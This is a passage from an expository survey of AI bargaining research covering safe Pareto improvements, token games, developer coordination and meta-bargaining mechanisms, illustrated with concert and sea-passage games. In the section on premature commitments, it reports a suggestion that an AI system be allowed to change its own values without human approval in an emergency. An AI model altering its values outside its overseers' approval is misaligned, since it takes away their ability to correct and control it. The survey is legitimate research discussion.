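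Offering a guaranteed minimum can also encourage hard bargaining during the renegotiation. Suppose player 1 would settle for (3, 1.5), but player 2 considers holding out for (2, 2). If player 2 would get nothing should this fail, holding out is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 75%. If player 2 is guaranteed at least 1, the chance need only be above 50%. Player 1 may therefore lose by making the offer, contrary to the assumption that player 2 will not withdraw other offers in response.

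DiGiovanni acknowledges this flaw in the published program, which makes its minimum offer to any partner that uses the same kind of program. DiGiovanni suggests making the offer only to partners that do not bargain harder because of it. Player 2 would then lose the minimum by holding out, though DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that this works. Another difficulty is that partners may judge an agent by a crude signal, such as whether it renegotiates at all, and treat every agent that does as easy to exploit.

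### Promises that others can check

These replies require each agent to verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. Player 1 has to know that player 2 would have insisted on Stravinsky even if player 1 had refused to renegotiate. Program games make this easy by assuming that players can read and understand each other's code. A company that negotiates with another company's trained agent may only be able to observe the agent's behavior.

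Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe improvements that rely only on promises others can check by watching the game. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises. The players can also make their own choices, so nobody has to inspect how a representative reasons.

One method is a token game. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole passage, and can back its claim with an announcement or with its navy. By default they claim only the disputed part, and if just one country sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both claimed the whole passage and one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. That total is higher, but neither country would claim the whole passage on its own initiative.

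The countries can use that extra value without agreeing on who should control the passage. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They promise beforehand to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each combination of choices. The lotteries turn every default payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

| Choices on paper | Payoffs by default | Payoffs through the token game |
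|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries could reach through a lottery with equal chances of (2, 2) and (−10, −10). Since the token game differs from the default game only in its units, the countries should make the same choices in both, and neither can end up worse off. A public source of random numbers lets anyone check that the countries ran the right lottery.

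No token game of this kind can help in the concert game. The outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) are already efficient, so a safe replacement must leave both unchanged. A change of units that keeps player 1's payoffs of 4 and 2 fixed must also keep 0 fixed, and the same is true for player 2 if the payoffs of 1 and 2 are fixed. Missing each other would therefore still be worth (0, 0). The sea passage example works because its default outcomes can be improved even when the countries do not clash.

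Disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions, does not help either. If player 1 gives up Bach, the players will meet at Stravinsky, which is worse for player 1 if player 2 would otherwise have come to Bach.

A third method does work if both players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then promise to act on the combination of those defaults. For example, they could keep any meeting they would have had and replace a missed one with (2, 1) or better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such an improvement exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after the players rule out actions that are always worse than another.

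It is hard to reveal the default credibly, because a player who knows that a clash will do little damage has a reason to pretend that it would have insisted. Trained agents may have an advantage over people here, because a company could perhaps hand over a copy of an agent it had trained before anyone proposed the arrangement. The agent's choice would show what the company had been prepared to demand.

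Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether disarmament can produce a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. A fast method does exist for token games that use lotteries, as in the sea passage example.

### Commitments made too early

Agents cannot use any of these methods if they have already made an incompatible commitment. If a company releases an agent that always goes to Bach and cannot renegotiate, it has ruled out a safe improvement for as long as the agent stays in use. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

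Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a strict rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. This safety rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone, so DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. Timing may matter too, because a surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first might set them too high, knowing that later threats will target something it does not really value.

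DiGiovanni expects that very capable systems will probably use safe improvements, but thinks the outcome is uncertain enough to justify preparing, since AI systems or the people in charge of them could make hasty commitments first. The agenda therefore includes tests of current models for several kinds of failure:

- recommending or making commitments that could rule out safe improvements
- failing to suggest a safe improvement where it would clearly help
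- misunderstanding the definition, even with an explanation at hand
- reasoning badly about other parties' incentives, or being overconfident on disputed questions
- making a high-stakes decision without first looking into such options.

An agent can have good reasons to refuse a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), so it is not always obvious what counts as a failure. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) therefore concentrates on behaviour that is unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni also warns that broader attempts to change how models bargain could do harm, and that results from current models may not carry over to future ones.

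In April 2026, DiGiovanni's informal impression was that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe improvements, even with a lot of background, though they could help with some tasks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers had posted a brief report on their first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements. They were also building a benchmark of how well models understand the subject, but had very few people to do the work.

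## Agreeing in advance on how to choose

Renegotiation guarantees only (2, 1) in the concert game, because the agents arrive with demands already fixed. Their developers could do better by agreeing before training on a welfare function, or on a procedure that takes two different functions and produces one outcome.

### Agreement between developers

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes two forms such an agreement could take. Developers could build separate systems with compatible features, or build a single joint system to avoid bargaining between separate systems.

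Agents can have compatible features without sharing a formula. A trained agent's decision rule may be only implicit in its learned behaviour, so Torges expects developers to agree on what goes into training, such as the rewards and the practice environment. For example, they could agree on a welfare function together with policies for identifying and punishing departures from it, common instructions for the people who rate agents' bargaining, or written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. Developers could also adopt a method for combining the agents' separate accounts of the game they are in, which would help with disagreements about facts.

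Each possible agreement favours one developer over another, so the developers face a bargaining problem. Torges models it as a game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer moves first, the other does best to follow. If they choose at the same time, they may choose differently. If they release new versions repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out, hoping the other will switch. A close race between developers resembles simultaneous choice, so in this model agreement is nearly certain only when one of them is clearly ahead.

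Developers have one advantage over the agents they build because they know less about who will gain from a given rule. Suppose two developers must choose a single rule for many concert games, and one of them expects its agent to be player 1 in a fraction r of them. Always going to Bach gives that developer an average payoff of 4r + (1 − r), or 1 + 3r, and always going to Stravinsky gives it 2, so it prefers Bach if r is above one third. The other developer's agent is player 1 in the remaining games, so both prefer Bach if r is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, as in the original dispute.

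Torges adds that people are more averse to losses than AI systems are likely to be, so they may care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting better terms. People may also not know which agreements are efficient, so they have a reason to explore possible deals before insisting on one.

The experiments on people partly support this argument. In the lawsuit experiment, pairs settled more often when they learned their sides only after reading the case. However, the students who chose rules for dividing investment proceeds disagreed even before they knew their positions. The developers' ignorance may also be temporary, because a company with records of thousands of negotiations can estimate how often its agent will be player 1.

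An agreement on compatible features should be easy to maintain. If the other agent always goes to Bach, no developer gains by sending its agent elsewhere, so nobody has to monitor compliance. Torges says a joint system would need costly new administrative structures. He knows of no case in which organisations merged or built one system instead of several just to solve a coordination problem, whereas technical standards are common. Still, Torges tends to favour a joint system on altruistic grounds, particularly in a close race, because it removes the bargaining altogether and is harder to back out of.

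Compatible features still need enforcement in games where agents can gain by cheating. In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent can profit by taking more coins than the agreed welfare function allows, so developers would also have to agree on how to detect and punish this.

The developers would also have to agree on the payoffs. Suppose both adopt the Nash function, but player 2's developer claims that Bach is worth 0.5 to player 2 instead of 1. Maximizing the function then means choosing Bach on one evening in six instead of one in two. Player 2's true average payoff rises from 1.5 to about 1.83, and player 1's falls from 3 to about 2.33.

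In their draft, Stastny and colleagues expect agreement on a welfare function to be easy in games as simple as this one. A single message naming the function, and perhaps whose favourite comes first, would be enough. In more complex systems, they think full coordination between principals on training agents to maximise the agreed function will probably be intractable. They therefore call for methods of "low-bandwidth coordination", in which principals exchange only a little information and still get most of the benefit. They cite earlier work on limited communication in fully cooperative games but propose no method for mixed-motive games, where principals could dispute the content of even a short message.

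Developers who are unaware of the problem might still solve it by accident. Torges suggests that two companies could notice that their early products interact badly and adjust them by trial and error, or that both might buy the same bargaining module from a third company because it performs well. Neither is certain to happen, and trial and error works only if early failures are mild enough for the companies to recover and learn from them.

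Several of the interventions Torges proposes would expose such failures sooner. Benchmarks could show developers how agents fail when nobody has coordinated their training. Tournaments between laboratories, or shared training environments, could reveal clashes that don't appear in self-play. Regulators could also require companies to test each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. Later developers would then adapt their systems to earlier ones, but this would give every developer a reason to release early.

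Bodies such as the Partnership on AI, the IEEE or the ISO could also host negotiations between developers. Handling several issues in one forum makes it easier for developers to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, and to arrange side payments. Researchers could identify and promote an obvious compromise. Torges leaves open how far antitrust law would allow competitors to make such agreements.

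### Procedures that accept rival functions

Developers who cannot agree on a welfare function might still agree on a procedure to follow when they favor different ones. Economists call this meta-bargaining, and Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the idea to van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*.

1. Each player names a welfare function.
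2. If both functions recommend the same outcome, the players adopt it.
3. If not, the players rule out every outcome that gives either of them more than its own function recommended for it.
4. They apply the same two functions to the outcomes that remain, and repeat the process until the recommendations meet.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions agree in the main concert game, so this example uses the version with a third concert, which is worth 0 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2. Suppose player 1 names the Nash function and player 2 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky function.

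| Round | Nash recommendation | Kalai-Smorodinsky recommendation | Most that each player may now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1.5 | 2.67, 1.67 | 3 and 1.67 |
| 2 | 3, 1.5 | 2.84, 1.58 | 3 and 1.58 |
| 3 | 3, 1.5 | 2.92, 1.54 | 3 and 1.54 |
| Limit | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 3 and 1.5 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky recommendation changes because it depends on player 2's best possible payoff, which each new ceiling lowers. The Nash recommendation stays the same because the Nash function satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the ceilings remove only outcomes it had not recommended.

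This is also the reason to propose the Nash function. If player 2 claims more than 1.5, the Nash outcome survives every cut, and the outcome picked by player 2's function has to move towards it. If player 2 claims less than 1.5, player 1 still gets 3. Each player can therefore secure its Nash payoff whatever function the other names. Because the Nash outcome is efficient, neither can get more while the other secures this much, so it is an equilibrium for both to name the Nash function. If both named the Kalai-Smorodinsky function instead, player 1 could raise its payoff from 2.67 to 3 by switching to the Nash function.

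The argument requires the player using the other function to concede eventually, but players using the utilitarian or egalitarian function never do, even though both functions also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the main concert game, a utilitarian player 1 claims 4 and an egalitarian player 2 claims 2. These are already the most each could get, so the ceilings remove nothing and the second round is identical to the first. Pairing either function with the Nash function also leads to permanent deadlock. Van Damme's theorem covers a large class of functions, but the class cannot include these two if every pair in it must reach agreement.

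A developer could exclude utilitarian and egalitarian functions by admitting only functions that are efficient, impartial and unaffected by rescaling. Nash's theorem implies that every such function except the Nash function must sometimes change its recommendation when options it didn't choose are removed. But a utilitarian or egalitarian developer has little reason to accept this requirement, since it rules out their own function before the procedure begins.

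The procedure can also produce an inefficient result, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*. This can happen when each player names the function that favours the other. If player 1 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky function and player 2 names the Nash function in the game with three concerts, player 1 claims 2.67 and player 2 claims 1.5. Both functions then select (2.67, 1.5), the best outcome still allowed, although either original recommendation would have been better for one player and no worse for the other. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified mechanism that leads to the same conclusions and has other desirable properties.

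Chun proposed a rival mechanism. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) reports that van Damme's and Chun's mechanisms each have only one function that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. Naeve-Steinweg then alters Chun's mechanism so that this function is the egalitarian one. An egalitarian developer therefore also has a mechanism to propose.

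That procedure would require an earlier agreement on units. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, explains that rescaling the players' payoffs changes the egalitarian outcome, so a mechanism for reaching it generally has to change too. If player 2's developer triples all of that player's payoffs, the two developers would have to decide whether the tripling means anything, and therefore whether to redesign the mechanism.

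*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the entry requirement. Any number of players may name any bargaining solution, including the utilitarian and egalitarian ones, and the result is still the Nash solution. Utilitarian developers can therefore propose the utilitarian solution but cannot expect to get the utilitarian outcome.

All these results assume that players choose functions to get as much as possible for themselves. A developer that wants the largest total welfare might name the utilitarian function even if its own agent would get more by naming another. The equilibrium therefore predicts the choices of self-interested developers better than those of developers who hold a standard of fairness for its own sake.

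Under a different design, the players' stated standards may matter little. In Naeve-Steinweg (1997), *The Averaging Mechanism*, each player's unique dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other does, is to propose a dictatorial solution that favours that player as much as possible. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution, which repeatedly moves to the midpoint between the best outcomes each player could still reach. In the game with three concerts, if players can forgo part of a payoff, the best outcomes are (4, 0) and (0, 2.5), with a midpoint of (2, 1.25). From there, the best outcomes are (3.5, 1.25) for player 1 and (2, 2) for player 2. Their midpoint is about (2.75, 1.63), which is efficient, so the process stops.

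### Disagreement about the procedure

These mechanisms lead to different outcomes, so anyone who can predict the outcome has a reason to argue about which mechanism to use. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". To choose between two welfare functions, the parties need a rule for choosing, and that rule will favour one of the functions.

This regress can be described in terms of higher-order norms. A first-order norm specifies how an agent plays and when it punishes. A second-order norm is a way of choosing between first-order norms, such as van Damme's procedure. A third-order norm is a way of choosing between such procedures, and so on. Agents that share a norm at any level can use it to settle disputes at the levels below, but adding another level does not help agents that share none.

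Four second-order norms would produce the following outcomes in the game with three concerts. The last norm comes from a mechanism in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), where players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or insist on them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Mechanism | Solution it leads to | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
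| Van Damme's or Trockel's | Nash | 3, 1.5 |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | 2.75, 1.63 |
| Chun's, as altered by Naeve-Steinweg | Egalitarian | 2, 2 |
| Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's, with full revision | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.67, 1.67 |

Player 1 would argue for van Damme's mechanism and player 2 for the altered version of Chun's. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) describes another mechanism, in which two players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. This leads to another efficient compromise, but it is based on a common numerical scale for both players' preferences, so a developer who objects to that scale could object to the mechanism.

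Arguing about mechanisms instead of outcomes does not necessarily narrow the dispute. Serrano describes a trivial mechanism that works for any solution. If all the players agree on the payoff profile that the solution recommends, they get it, and otherwise they get a bad outcome. A utilitarian developer could propose the version that yields (4, 1) and an egalitarian developer the version that yields (2, 2), and they would have as much at stake as before. So the fact that some mechanism leads to a solution is not evidence that the solution is fair.

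The stakes shrink if the parties accept some common constraints at each level. For example, they might both accept Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's mechanism and disagree only about whether players may revise their claims. The mechanism leads to the Nash solution, (3, 1.5), if no revisions are allowed, and to (2.67, 1.67) with full revision. Player 1 then has a third of a point at stake and player 2 a sixth, compared with 2 points and 1 point in the dispute between always going to Bach and always going to Stravinsky.

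Players have more reason to give way when the stakes are smaller. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, player 1 should hold out for the Nash solution only if it thinks player 2 is more than 89% likely to give way. In the original dispute, the threshold for holding out for Bach was 50%. Player 2's threshold rises from 50% to 90%.

But if the players fail to agree, they still lose the entire benefit of an agreement. Smaller stakes also do not help them choose the same option if they must choose simultaneously without talking. In the mixed equilibrium of this narrower dispute, they match 50% of the time, barely more than the 44% in the original concert game. People in the focal-point experiment did even worse when only ten cents were at stake. A smaller disagreement at a higher level is useful mainly to parties who can respond to each other's proposals.

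Repeating one procedure, as opposed to adding levels, can reliably reduce the loss. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) analyses a procedure that improves the disagreement point at every stage and approaches an efficient outcome. A simple way to improve the disagreement point is to guarantee each player the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for that player. In the main concert game, the utilitarian proposal of (4, 1) and the egalitarian proposal of (2, 2) would guarantee (2, 1). The egalitarian function measures gains from this new point, so its proposal becomes (2.67, 1.67), while the utilitarian proposal stays at (4, 1). The guarantee rises to (2.67, 1), then to (3.11, 1), and approaches (4, 1).

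Each round reduces the loss, but player 1 ends up with everything it asked for. The utilitarian function prevails here because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point, much as the Nash function prevails in van Damme's procedure because it doesn't depend on options that nobody chose. Player 2's developer could work this out beforehand and refuse to take part.

Torges considers that capable agents might end the regress without a prior agreement by discussing which axioms a bargaining solution should satisfy and finding a solution that both can accept. They could do this only if their training had left them willing to revise their standards, and Torges sees no guarantee that training will select for this willingness.

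A guaranteed minimum such as (2, 1) would limit the parties' losses at whatever level they fail to agree, but like renegotiation, it could also encourage them to hold out.
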